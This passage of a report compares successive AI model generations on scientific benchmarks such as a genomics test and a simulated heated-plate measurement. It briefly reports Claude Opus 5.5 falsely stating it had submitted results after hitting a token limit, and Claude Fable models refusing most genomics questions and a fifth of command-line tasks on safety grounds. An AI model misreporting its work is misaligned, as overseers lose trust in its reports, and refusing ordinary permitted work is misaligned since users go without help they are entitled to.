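| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 19,500 | 24.4% |

At roughly equal tokens, Sol scores 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.5. This gap is almost as large as at best effort, so longer reasoning does not explain it. Sol's pass rate is ten times GPT-5.2's at roughly equal tokens, compared with about six times at best effort. Luna scores above GPT-5.5 at best effort but falls below it, to the level of GPT-5.4, when tokens are roughly equal.

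The token counts are averages of what the models used, and Li and Ho did not impose a cap. A model may use far more tokens on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the table doesn't show how each model would do with a limit of 20,000 tokens.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Li and Ho read selected runs of GPT-5.5 and Sol to find out what had improved. They concluded that both models tend to notice warning signs in the data, but that Sol more often changes its analysis in response. They call the failure to act on a noticed warning sign the "notice-act gap".

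One of the three published pairs comes from a problem about how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein. The data contain measurements of six peptides, which are fragments of the protein, along with reference samples that make different plates comparable. Both models excluded four bad reference samples and corrected for differences between plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six peptides. Sol first estimated the variant's effect on each peptide separately, found that two disagreed with the rest, and averaged the other four. Sol's choice was correct because a variant can distort the measurement of one peptide without changing the amount of protein.

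The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Li and Ho chose the runs by hand and do not report how often each kind of failure happened. The excerpts come from the short account of its method that a model submits with its answer, which may omit things the model noticed or did. In the peptide example, GPT-5.5's account does not mention any disagreement between the peptides. The model may have noticed the disagreement and ignored it, as Li and Ho's explanation implies, or it may never have checked for one. One of the outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, thought that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data and were not cautious enough about them, which is consistent with both possibilities.

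An evaluator could separate the two by telling GPT-5.5 in the prompt that two peptides disagree. If it then dropped them, it had probably failed to notice the disagreement the first time. Li and Ho suggest that future versions may score the stages of an analysis separately, which would also help show where each model goes wrong.

### How far to trust a vendor's own test

OpenAI built GeneBench-Pro, ran it and published the results, and it has an interest in showing that its new models are better than its old ones. The grading leaves little room for favouritism, since a script compares each answer with a fixed key. But the outside experts checked only the problems and not the runs, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison between generations on the full test because OpenAI has released only ten problems. Those ten let readers inspect the test, but they are nearly useless for measuring a model,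 since Sol's score on them at max effort was 24% with a margin of 23 points either way.

The comparison with other vendors is less reliable than the comparison among GPT models. The best model outside the GPT family, Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, scored 16.0%, a result Li and Ho obtained in OpenAI's harness. OpenAI suspected that the test might be biased against its models, because GPT models were used during development to evaluate problems and make them harder. That process may also have affected the score gaps between GPT models.

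Scores on the original test, which Li and Ho (2026) described in *GeneBench* two months earlier, suggest how much the choice of problems matters. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% on the original test and 12.0% on GeneBench-Pro. The gap between the Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 shrank from 22.4 points on the original test to 12.0 on GeneBench-Pro. The models were the same, but Li and Ho had redesigned 54 of the original 103 problems, removed three and added 29.

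### Later scores, and the 50 harder problems

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports GeneBench-Pro scores of 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and Ho reported 28.7% for Sol in June, and OpenAI does not explain the change. If it again made ten attempts at each problem, chance would rarely move a score by 3.6 points, so the problems or the setup probably changed. The best estimate of Astra's gain over Sol is therefore 4.8 points, because OpenAI published those two scores together. Using the June score for Sol would give 8.4 points. The software company Vellum, in its account of the launch, gave 37.8% for Astra and 28.7% for Sol, a gain of 9.1 points.

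Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the newest Claude models in that launch table, have no GeneBench-Pro scores because, OpenAI says, they refused most of the questions. The benchmark therefore can't show how they compare with Astra on genomic analysis.

OpenAI also gave 50 unreleased problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, so that someone other than the vendor could run them. In late November 2026, however, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, its list of the tests it runs, did not include GeneBench-Pro. The only scores for this subset are the ones Li and Ho published themselves in June:

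| Model at best effort | All 129 problems | The 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 16.3% |

The subset is harder because Li and Ho favored relatively difficult problems when choosing it. On these 50 problems, there is no measurable progress from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and Terra does as well as Sol. Sol still leads GPT-5.5 by 11.7 points. If Artificial Analysis publishes results for newer models, the right baseline will be Sol's 16.3% on the subset, not its higher score on the full test.

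## What do newer Claude models do differently in a laboratory measurement?

The genomic test did not show whether GPT-5.5 had missed the warning signs in its data or had noticed and ignored them. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, records every experiment and every fit an agent makes, so the two failures can be examined separately. The agent's task is a routine laboratory measurement of how a material conducts and stores heat.

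On the hardest tasks, the agent had to state a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges contained it 39% of the time, Sonnet 5.5's 56%, Opus 5.5's 62% and Fable 5.2's 99%. Much of the increase from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 comes from a difference in how long the two models think by default.

### The heated plate

The sample is a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front face, and thermometers record the temperature. The agent has to find the conductivity (how easily heat flows through the material), the heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and the heat-loss coefficient (how fast the rear face loses heat to the air). It reports an estimate and a 95% range for each. It also predicts the result of a much stronger and longer heating run that it is not allowed to carry out.

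The agent starts with data from one experiment and a simulator of heat flowing through a plate. It can design up to four more experiments, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the thermometer positions. It can then fit the simulator to the readings by finding the property values that best reproduce them.

In 38 of the 93 tasks, the real sample has a feature that the simulator lacks, and the agent has no correct simulator to switch to. The conductivity may change with temperature, a glued joint may run through the plate, the front face may radiate heat, or heat may escape through the sides. The fit can still look excellent. For one sample with a glued joint, the simulated curve nearly matched the readings, but the fitted conductivity was 12% too low. The small differences that remained between the curve and the readings pointed to the problem, because they followed a pattern and reached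 about 25 times the thermometer noise.

The "real" sample is a simulation with a finer grid and the extra physics, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. Other tasks have different traps, such as a simulator whose calculation steps are too coarse. About 30% of the tasks have no trap, which exposes agents that distrust everything.

### How the interval score works

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the reported ranges. An honest agent should score about 95%. But an agent could reach full coverage by reporting absurdly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues also compute an interval score, where lower is better. If *l* and *u* are the ends of the range and *y* is the true value, all as base-10 logarithms, then

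interval score = (*u* − *l*) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses *y*)

In one practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70 and Opus 5.5 reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The width of that range is log(1.75/0.80) = 0.340, and it misses the true value by log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058. The conductivity score is the width plus 40 times the miss, or 0.340 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72, which contains the true value, so its score is just the width, 0.025. Even a range as wide as 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored 0.60, much better than Opus's score.

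Because of the factor of 40, an agent scores best on average by reporting its true 95% range. Raising the top of the range slightly always adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 40 times as much if the truth lies higher still. Raising the top therefore improves the average score until the chance that the truth lies above it falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same argument applies at the bottom, which leaves a 95% chance that the truth lies inside the range.

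A run's score is the average over the three properties. A score of about 0.01 is excellent, and anything above 1 means the agent was confidently wrong.

### The Claude models at their default settings

Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of the 93 tasks, for a total of 2,511 runs. They froze the tasks before any model saw them. All nine models had the same harness, prompt, tools and limits, apart from one workaround for Fable 5.2. Each ran at its provider's default reasoning setting. These are the results for the five Claude models and GPT-6 Astra on the 38 tasks with missing physics:

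| Model | Default reasoning | Coverage | Interval score | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no extended thinking | 39% | 1.39 | 8,200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium effort | 49% | 1.35 | 7,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high effort | 56% | 0.75 | 2,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium effort | 62% | 0.77 | 3,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high effort | 99% | 0.020 | 20,800 |
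| GPT-6 Astra | provider's default | 94% | 0.037 | 3,300 |

The two Sonnet models provide the study's only comparison of generations within one tier. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025 and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in between. The study did not test those two intermediate models, so its results don't show when in that year the gain came. The reasoning setting also changed, because Sonnet 4.5 ran without extended thinking, its separate phase of reasoning before an answer.

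Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are tiers of one generation, and Anthropic released them within 15 days of each other. Fable 5.2 differs from Opus 5.5 in both generation and tier, so the 37-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

The Sonnet gain is probably real, but both models are still unreliable. Sonnet 5.5's interval score is about 1.9 times better than Sonnet 4.5's. Weston and colleagues published no paired test of the two Sonnets, because below the top two models they published tests only for neighbours in the ranking. However, Opus 5.5's lead over Haiku 5.5 is about the same size, at 1.8 times, and its interval runs from 1.4 to 2.2, well above the value of 1 that would mean no difference.

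The two Sonnets differ far more on the tasks where the simulator has the right physics but calculates too coarsely. A model can fix this with a standard check, refining the calculation until the answer stops changing. Sonnet 4.5's coverage on these tasks was 37%, while Sonnet 5.5 and the other newer Claude models reached 100%. On the tasks with no trap, every Claude model's coverage was at least 95%.

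Grading only the predictions for the extra heating run would have hidden the remaining weakness. In runs with missing physics, these predictions were within the stated range every time for all the newer Claude models and 78% of the time for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would therefore have received the same perfect score.

### Diagnosing the problem and correcting for it

In each of the 38 tasks, an agent has to recognise that the simulator lacks some physics and still get the right property values. To measure recognition, Weston and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judge whether each written conclusion named the hidden effect as the cause of the misfit. The judges didn't know which model had written each conclusion. They agreed on 98% of the conclusions, and a diagnosis counted only if both accepted it. Nobody checked their verdicts against those of human judges, but the verdicts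 don't affect the interval scores.

The other columns below describe what the agents did. A gentle experiment uses at most half the heater power of the initial experiment. The misfit is the typical difference between the simulator's output and the data the agent based its answer on, as a multiple of the thermometer noise.

| Model at default | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle experiment | Based its answer on one experiment | Misfit |
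|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 17% | 4% | 27.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 7% | 19% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25% | 42% | 56% | 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8% | 39% | 21.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 50% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 70% | 96% | 1.4 |

Gentle heating works because it keeps the plate close to room temperature, where the simulator's assumption of constant conductivity causes little error. If a material's conductivity rises with temperature, strong heating makes the fitted value too high. Short experiments also help when heat escapes through the sides, because they end before much of it is lost.

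The agent then has to base its answer on the data that the simulator can reproduce. If it fits gentle and strong experiments together, it gets a compromise that is wrong for both. In the practice task with a true conductivity of 0.70, Opus ran only strong experiments. A straight line through its two fits, extended to zero heating, gives 0.71. Opus nevertheless reported 1.2, and its range of 0.80 to 1.75 excluded the true value. Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.70.

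A glued joint needs a different approach. Astra placed thermometers inside one plate and found an unusually large temperature drop between one quarter and one half of the way through. It then estimated the conductivity from the material outside that region.

Astra and Fable 5.2 reached high coverage because their estimates were closer to the true value; their ranges were no wider than those of the other models. The typical error was about 0.2% for Astra and 17% for Opus, whose ranges typically extended only about 8% either side of its estimate. Opus also stopped early, using on average 2.1 of its four extra experiments, while Astra and Fable 5.2 used almost all of theirs.

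Sonnet 5.5 took more of the right steps than Sonnet 4.5, but often failed to combine them. It ran a gentle experiment in 48 runs, but in 37 of those it still based its answer on data that the simulator could not explain. Coverage in those 37 runs was 49%.

Naming the missing physics did not guarantee a correct measurement either. Opus's ranges contained the true value 77% of the time when it named the effect, which implies about 54% when it didn't. Astra's ranges contained the true value 100% of the time when it named the effect and 82% when it didn't. Astra named heat loss through the sides in only 1 of 33 runs, yet its ranges contained the true value 85% of the time on those tasks. A grader who rewarded the right explanation would therefore have overrated Opus and underrated Astra.

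Opus usually fails to identify the problem, and when it does identify it, it often fails to correct for it. Li and Ho could not tell these two failures apart in GPT-5.5.

### Telling the model what to do

A model might fail to correct its measurement because it never thinks of a method, or because it can't carry one out. To find out which, Weston and colleagues added one of three hints to the prompt for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5:

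- general advice on good scientific practice, such as looking for patterns in the misfit;
- a warning that the fit's ranges assume a correct simulator, with advice to widen them;
- Astra's strategy, which is to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and base the answer on those data.

The advice to widen the ranges had no detectable effect on any of the three models. General advice helped only Opus, and only slightly. Astra's strategy improved the interval score by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku, but coverage rose by only 4 points for Opus, not at all for Sonnet and by 7 points for Haiku. The estimates moved closer to the true values, but the models also reported narrower ranges, which still often missed those values.

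The strategy worked best where the model could follow it by changing a single setting. Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98% when conductivity depended on temperature. Coverage barely changed for glued joints, where turning down the heater is not enough, and stayed at about a third for heat loss through the sides.

Weston and colleagues had written the strategy hint after reading Astra's runs on the same tasks, so the hint may have been tailored to those tasks. They therefore pre-registered a second test on new tasks. The interval scores improved by a similar amount, 1.7 to 2.2 times, and coverage again hardly changed. With the hint, Opus ran gentle experiments in 93% of its runs, up from 6%. Opus could follow the instruction, so not thinking of the method explains only part of its failure.

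### Letting the model think longer

Reasoning effort made far more difference than any hint. Weston and colleagues pre-registered a test of Opus 5.5 at max effort and later added other models and settings. These are the results on the same 38 tasks, without hints:

| Model | Setting | Coverage | Interval score against its own default | Output tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
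| Sonnet 4.5 | default | 39% | | 8,200 | $0.32 |
| | 32,000-token thinking budget | 45% | no detectable change | 12,200 | $0.39 |
| Haiku 5.5 | medium (default) | 49% | | 7,400 | $0.01 |
| | max | 90% | 11× better | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high (default) | 56% | | 2,700 | $0.07 |
| | max | 89% | 7.7× better | 86,100 | $1.61 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium (default) | 62% | | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| | high | 76% | 2.9× better | 5,100 | $0.28 |
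| | xhigh | 97% | 28× better | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| | max | 93% | 23× better | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Fable 5.2 | low | 80% | 12× worse | 2,800 | $0.24 |
| | medium | 85% | 5.5× worse | 4,100 | $0.35 |
| | high (default) | 99% | | 20,800 | $1.56 |
| | max | 98% | 1.4× worse | 98,300 | $5.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 94% | | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| | max | 100% | 2.1× better | 19,200 | $3.10 |

Some non-default settings, including Opus at xhigh, had only one run per task. Opus's 28-fold improvement at xhigh has an interval from 17 to 46, so the improvement is clear, though its exact size is uncertain. Most of it comes between high and xhigh, where Opus writes about nine times as many tokens. At xhigh, Opus is no longer detectably behind Astra's default, and Fable 5.2's lead at default shrinks to 1.4 times.

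Weston and colleagues call the ability to correct the measurement "latent" in the Claude 5.5 models, because the same models show it when they think for longer. Simply reporting wider ranges would not explain this result, because interval scores also improved on the tasks with no trap, where unnecessarily wide ranges would have made them worse.

Opus still worked differently from Astra when it thought for longer. At max effort, it named the missing physics in 93% of runs and based its answer on a single experiment in 99% of them, but it ran a gentle experiment in only 18%. It mostly worked out which of its existing data to trust and reported a suitable uncertainty, whereas Astra designed experiments whose results the simulator could reproduce.

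The result for Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not have thought for long enough to use it. Its thinking budget allowed 32,000 tokens, but its total output rose only from 8,200 to 12,200 tokens, a small fraction of what Sonnet 5.5 wrote at max. Length alone is not sufficient, since the open model Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run and reached only 38% coverage. Either way, Sonnet 5.5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by much more at the highest settings tested than at default.

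Fable 5.2 at low effort and Opus 5.5 at default write similar amounts, 2,800 and 3,500 tokens respectively. At these settings, Fable's coverage is 80%, compared with 62% for Opus, and its interval score is about three times better. Fable also runs gentle experiments in 47% of its runs, compared with 8% for Opus. Fable's advantage is much smaller here than when both models run at default. Astra does better than either with about as many tokens.

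As with Willison's drawings, the amount of thinking at the same effort setting varied widely between models. At "high", Sonnet 5.5 wrote 2,700 tokens per run, Opus 5.5 wrote 5,100 and Fable 5.2 wrote 20,800. Anthropic's *Effort* advises developers to test several levels on each new model instead of carrying over an old setting.

Default settings can also differ from those used for a vendor's published scores. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the company's results for that model use max effort unless otherwise noted, while the default is medium. On the heated plate, coverage was 93% at max effort and 62% at medium.

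The models rank differently again by cost. Haiku 5.5 at max reached 90% coverage for 9 cents a run, less than a third of the cost of Sonnet 4.5 at default, which reached 39%. Opus at xhigh cost about the same as Fable at default and did slightly worse. Astra was expensive for how little it wrote because about 80% of its bill was for caching the conversation on Amazon's platform. OpenAI's own interface doesn't charge for that, so Weston and colleagues treat tokens as the fairer measure of efficiency.

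### When a newer model breaks the harness

Opus's coverage was lower at max than at xhigh, mostly because of the harness. Weston and colleagues capped total input at 600,000 tokens per run, and the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that earlier thinking which stays in the conversation counts as input again. If each turn added 3,000 tokens, for example, the run would pass the limit on its 20th turn, when the conversation was only 60,000 tokens long.

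At the limit, the agent gets one last turn in which it can only submit its answer. Across the 66 tasks in the effort test, Opus at max hit the limit in 33 of 198 runs and then failed to submit. In 16 of those runs, it still wrote that it had submitted its results, or something similar. These runs counted as misses.

Weston and colleagues then reran the 33 runs with twice the budget. Opus submitted an answer in 22, and its coverage on the missing-physics tasks rose from 93% to 99%. The evaluators chose the tight limit, but Opus's false reports of having submitted were its own errors. Fable 5.2 at max hit the same limit in 60 of 66 runs and submitted every time, so the limit may have lowered its score without causing any outright failures.

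The last turn caused a different problem for Fable 5.2. The harness normally removes every tool except the one for submitting, but Fable rejects a changed list of tools once its reasoning is part of the conversation. For this model, Weston and colleagues left the list unchanged and had the harness refuse calls to every other tool. Runs with the older models had not shown that either part of the harness could fail. An evaluator who adds a new model to a ladder should therefore read its failed runs before counting them against the model.

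### One kind of experiment

Every task involves heat flowing through a plate. Weston and colleagues chose a single problem so they would know the true answer and could control what was wrong with the simulator. They argue that the skill of recognising that a model is wrong and working around the fault when measuring applies well beyond heat. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested it in another field. The remedies are specific to heat flow, and an AI model that has learned to heat a sample gently may not know the equivalent step in chemistry or genetics.

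Weston and colleagues also have no results from human scientists, so the scores can't be compared with an expert's on the same four experiments. Other researchers can extend the ladder using the public task generator and harness. Weston and colleagues will also test further models on the private tasks on request, which could fill the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

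## Does a newer model always do better science?

Newer models usually score higher on average, but they can still score lower than their predecessors in one field or on one kind of task. Occasionally a newer model scores lower overall. Most of the published declines on scientific tasks are small, and many could be due to chance.

The broadest evidence of steady gains comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI results on hacking challenges. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved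 those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except the medical one.

### A gain that came almost entirely from one category

Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports new scores on the institute's set of about 2,400 research problems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 55.3%, both in the simple ReAct harness at max effort. Opus 4.7 cost $3.54 per problem, about 62% more than Opus 4.6.

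Part of the extra cost may come from Opus 4.7's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and produces up to 35% more of them for the same words. Even after adjusting for a 35% increase, Opus 4.7 would still have cost about 20% more at the same price per token.

AstaBench has four categories: literature, code and execution, data analysis, and end-to-end discovery, where an agent turns a research idea into working code and a written report. Opus 4.7 gained 10.2 points on end-to-end discovery, which a Claude model grades, and lost slightly on code and execution. If the four categories count equally, end-to-end discovery accounts for about 2.55 points of the 2.7-point overall gain, and the other three together barely changed. A scientist who only wants an agent to run existing code would have paid more for Opus 4.7 without getting better results.

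Opus 4.7 scored about 70% on the end-to-end problems, compared with about 60% for Opus 4.6, but it also took 54% more steps and cost 65% more. An agent can score this well and still finish few projects. In Ai2's first round of results, the best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps on the hardest end-to-end problems, but it completed only 3% of those problems perfectly.

The GPT models made a larger gain in the same round, from 46.5% for GPT-5.4 to 52.9% for GPT-5.5. The pattern across categories was almost the reverse of Claude's. GPT-5.5 led the new models on code and data analysis but was still weak at end-to-end discovery.

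### Ten fields with four tasks each

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests whether an agent can rediscover the findings of a published paper. The agent receives a research question, related literature and the raw data, but not the paper. In one astronomy task, it must work out from measurements of two black holes which masses a hypothetical lightweight particle could have. GPT-5.1 then scores the agent's report against a list of criteria that experts drew up from the paper. A score of 50 means the report is as good as the paper.

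No model came close to 50. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score of the 17 models tested in a common harness, at 20.7, and Opus 4.6 came second with 19.9. By field, however, Opus 4.6 was ahead in six of ten:

| Field | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 35.1 | 32.9 | −2.2 |
| Chemistry | 7.2 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
| Earth science | 30.4 | 22.5 | −7.9 |
| Energy | 26.0 | 23.2 | −2.8 |
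| Information science | 12.8 | 13.9 | +1.1 |
| Life science | 12.7 | 12.8 | +0.1 |
| Materials | 20.0 | 24.1 | +4.1 |
| Mathematics | 22.4 | 18.9 | −3.5 |
| Neuroscience | 7.4 | 9.7 | +2.3 |
| Physics | 35.0 | 34.2 | −0.8 |

The models' scores by field don't match their overall scores. Those field scores average 20.9 for Opus 4.6 and 19.6 for Opus 4.7, which puts the older model first. Each field has four tasks, so this average should equal the overall score, as it does for Claude Code and the other ready-made agents in the study. The mismatch may arise because some models have no score on a few tasks, which would give the remaining tasks more weight. Until someone explains it, the results don't establish which of the two models did better overall, let alone in Earth science.

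Forty tasks are too few to support claims about single fields. The four Earth science tasks concern glacier mass, weather modification, coastal risk and global forecasting, and a 32-point difference on any one of them would produce the whole 7.9-point drop. The drop is also about two standard deviations from the average of the other nine changes, which is roughly where the most extreme of ten fields would be expected to fall by chance.

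The spread of the changes also gives a rough estimate of how large a test would need to be. If the spread is entirely random, an evaluator would need about 40 tasks in each field, rather than 40 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

In other families tested in *ResearchClawBench*, some newer models scored higher than their predecessors and others scored lower. Kimi K2.6 scored 18.0, compared with 14.0 for K2.5, while Grok 4.3 scored 12.4, compared with 13.5 for Grok 4.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.6 points despite being in a lower tier.

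### When the scientist supplies the plan

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 published studies in computational biology. For each study, the agent receives the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective, and a plan that specifies the analyses. It must produce 4 to 14 files, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between groups. A program compares each file with the published version, and the score is the share of files that match closely enough.

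GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 48%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 44%. The gap of about 4 points is smaller than a single task, since each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points. On GeneBench-Pro, Sol's pass rate was more than twice GPT-5.5's.

The two tests measure different things, which may explain much of the contrast. GeneBench-Pro's prompts don't specify the method, and Li and Ho concluded that Sol did better because it changed its analysis when the data required it. An agent that follows a set plan has fewer chances to do that. Koch's scoring also gives credit for each correct file, so it doesn't magnify a moderate improvement as GeneBench-Pro's all-or-nothing grading can. With only 20 tasks, chance could also have hidden a bigger gain.

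Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 finished two points apart overall, but GLM 5.2 scored 50% on a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, while GPT-5.5 scored 25%. Two models from the same vendor could differ in the same way.

Koch had a language model label the failures in each run. Stopping too early and repeating the same failed step were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. Among the 65 runs in the top quarter, only one stopped early and none kept repeating a failed step. A model that no longer stops too early should therefore score a good deal higher, but its successors can't repeat that gain and would have to fix subtler faults, such as using the wrong method. Across all models, the average score fell from 30% for files made directly from the raw data to 24% for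 files that needed three or more stages of analysis.

The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Running all 13 models on all 20 tasks once more would cost about $11,000, which helps explain why long scientific tests rarely include many repeats.

### A newer model behind its predecessor

LamaLab and M3RG's *MaCBench* tracks how well models that read images perform on 34 kinds of task in chemistry and materials science. Its public charts put a red triangle on every release that scored lower than the previous one in its family. The number of triangles is a poor measure of how often models get worse, because even if two successive models were equally good, the newer one would score lower on about half the tasks and get about 17 triangles.

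The most carefully controlled reversal comes from a test of office and professional work, not science. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 tasks, each made up of five linked assignments. An agent passes an assignment and unlocks the next only if it meets every item on a checklist. In the first trial, it could submit each assignment once. In the second, it received feedback after a failure and could try once more.

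Three successive Gemini Flash models took the test with the same harness, tools and order of tasks:

| Model | Trial | Assignments passed (of 600) | Tasks finished (of 120) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | One submission | 126 | 6 | 389 million |
| | With feedback | 141 | 9 | 603 million |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | One submission | 152 | 10 | 486 million |
| | With feedback | 202 | 19 | 902 million |
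| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One submission | 127 | 4 | 796 million |
| | With feedback | 184 | 14 | 1,741 million |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came first in both trials, while 3.8 used far more tokens and scored lower. Differences between harnesses can't explain this, but chance could, because each model went through each trial only once. Gemini 3.7 led 3.8 by 4.2 percentage points in the first trial and 3.0 in the second. Assuming the tasks are independent, the margins of error on those leads are about ±7 and ±9 points. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the margins, though perhaps not enough to rule out chance.

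The tasks are also not fully independent, because the harness keeps notes from one task to the next. A useful lesson early in a run can help with many later tasks, so a lucky or unlucky start could affect the whole score. The result is decent evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash was not much better than 3.7 in this harness at default settings, but much weaker evidence that it was worse.

### Worse on 10 to 30% of tasks

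Reversals are more common on individual tasks than in overall scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. The figure comes from a footnote, which attributes it to forthcoming work that does not appear to be out yet. The footnote doesn't give the number of attempts per task or the size of drop that counts as "worse".

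Those details matter because chance alone could produce a figure in this range. Suppose each model attempts every task five times, as in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, and any drop in successes counts as worse. If both models have a 90% chance of success on each attempt, the newer one will record fewer successes on 27% of tasks. If both have a 50% chance, the figure is 38%. A model that improved from 80% to 90% on every task would still appear worse on about 17% of them. Chance produces no drops on tasks that both models always pass or always fail, so the expected figure depends on the mix of tasks.

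AISI may well have allowed for this. If the drops in its data are larger or more consistent than chance would produce, progress is much less even than the averages suggest.

An overall gain is the number of tasks gained minus the number lost, so a small gain can hide many losses. *The Regression Tax* (2026) reports both counts for skill libraries, collections of written instructions that developers add to an agent. Across 18 comparisons, the libraries led to 553 newly solved tasks and 324 newly failed ones, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. All 18 libraries made the agent fail at least two tasks that it had solved without them. The model stayed the same, so these numbers don't predict the effect of a new release. Evaluators could, however, publish the same two counts for every pair of models on a ladder.

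### Telling chance from a real loss

The first check is to rerun both models on the tasks where the newer one did worse. The older model has to be included because it will have been lucky on many of them. A drop caused by chance should mostly disappear, but if it persists, the newer model is worse on those tasks under those settings.

Repeated attempts also distinguish a loss of capability from a loss of reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability loss as an agent no longer solving a task on any attempt, and a reliability loss as it still succeeding, but on only some attempts. The paper applies this distinction to the same model with and without added hazards in its working environment. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the ordinary tasks with one attempt each, but solved only 44% of the hazardous versions in at least one of four attempts. All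 13 models with four attempts per task lost more capability than reliability.

The same distinction would work for two generations, although a few failures can't prove that the newer model has lost an ability. If the two models were equally good, the older one could still solve a task in at least two of five attempts while the newer one failed all five. This would happen by chance on up to about 9% of tasks. Running more attempts on just those tasks would remove most of the false alarms.

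A model can also have an ability but not use it, as with Claude Opus 5.5 on the heated plate at its default effort. A drop in performance counts as a loss of ability only if it persists with more reasoning, a larger budget and clear instructions. Otherwise, the newer model's default behavior has changed, which may be just as bad in practice for a scientist who runs it at default settings.

If training trades one ability for another, scores should fall on one kind of task and rise on another. Opus 4.7's AstaBench results roughly fit this pattern, with a gain on end-to-end discovery and a drop on code. But the drop was small, and a pattern noticed after seeing the scores needs to be confirmed on new tasks and in more than one harness.

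Developers can look for trade-offs by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) does this for agents trained on several kinds of work. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three checkpoints during training. The paper interprets the gap as ability that the agents gained and then partly lost, and proposes a way to recover it.

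Some of that gap may be chance too, since it compares one checkpoint with many. If ten checkpoints each had a 40% chance of solving a task, at least three would solve it 83% of the time, while the last would solve it only 40% of the time. On web research tasks, the gap widened during training, but this could also happen without forgetting, because each new checkpoint adds another chance to succeed. Giving the final checkpoint several attempts at each task would help show how much of the gap is chance. Outside evaluators can't compare checkpoints of Claude or GPT models this way because they have access only to the finished releases.

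Safeguards can lower a newer model's score without changing its ability. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Claude Fable 5 refused 20.9% of attempts on safety grounds and the older Opus 4.8 took over. About a fifth of the newer model's result therefore depends on the older one. An evaluator who logs refusals and handovers can score the remaining attempts separately, as long as they compare both models on the same tasks.

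## How does the token budget change the distance between generations?

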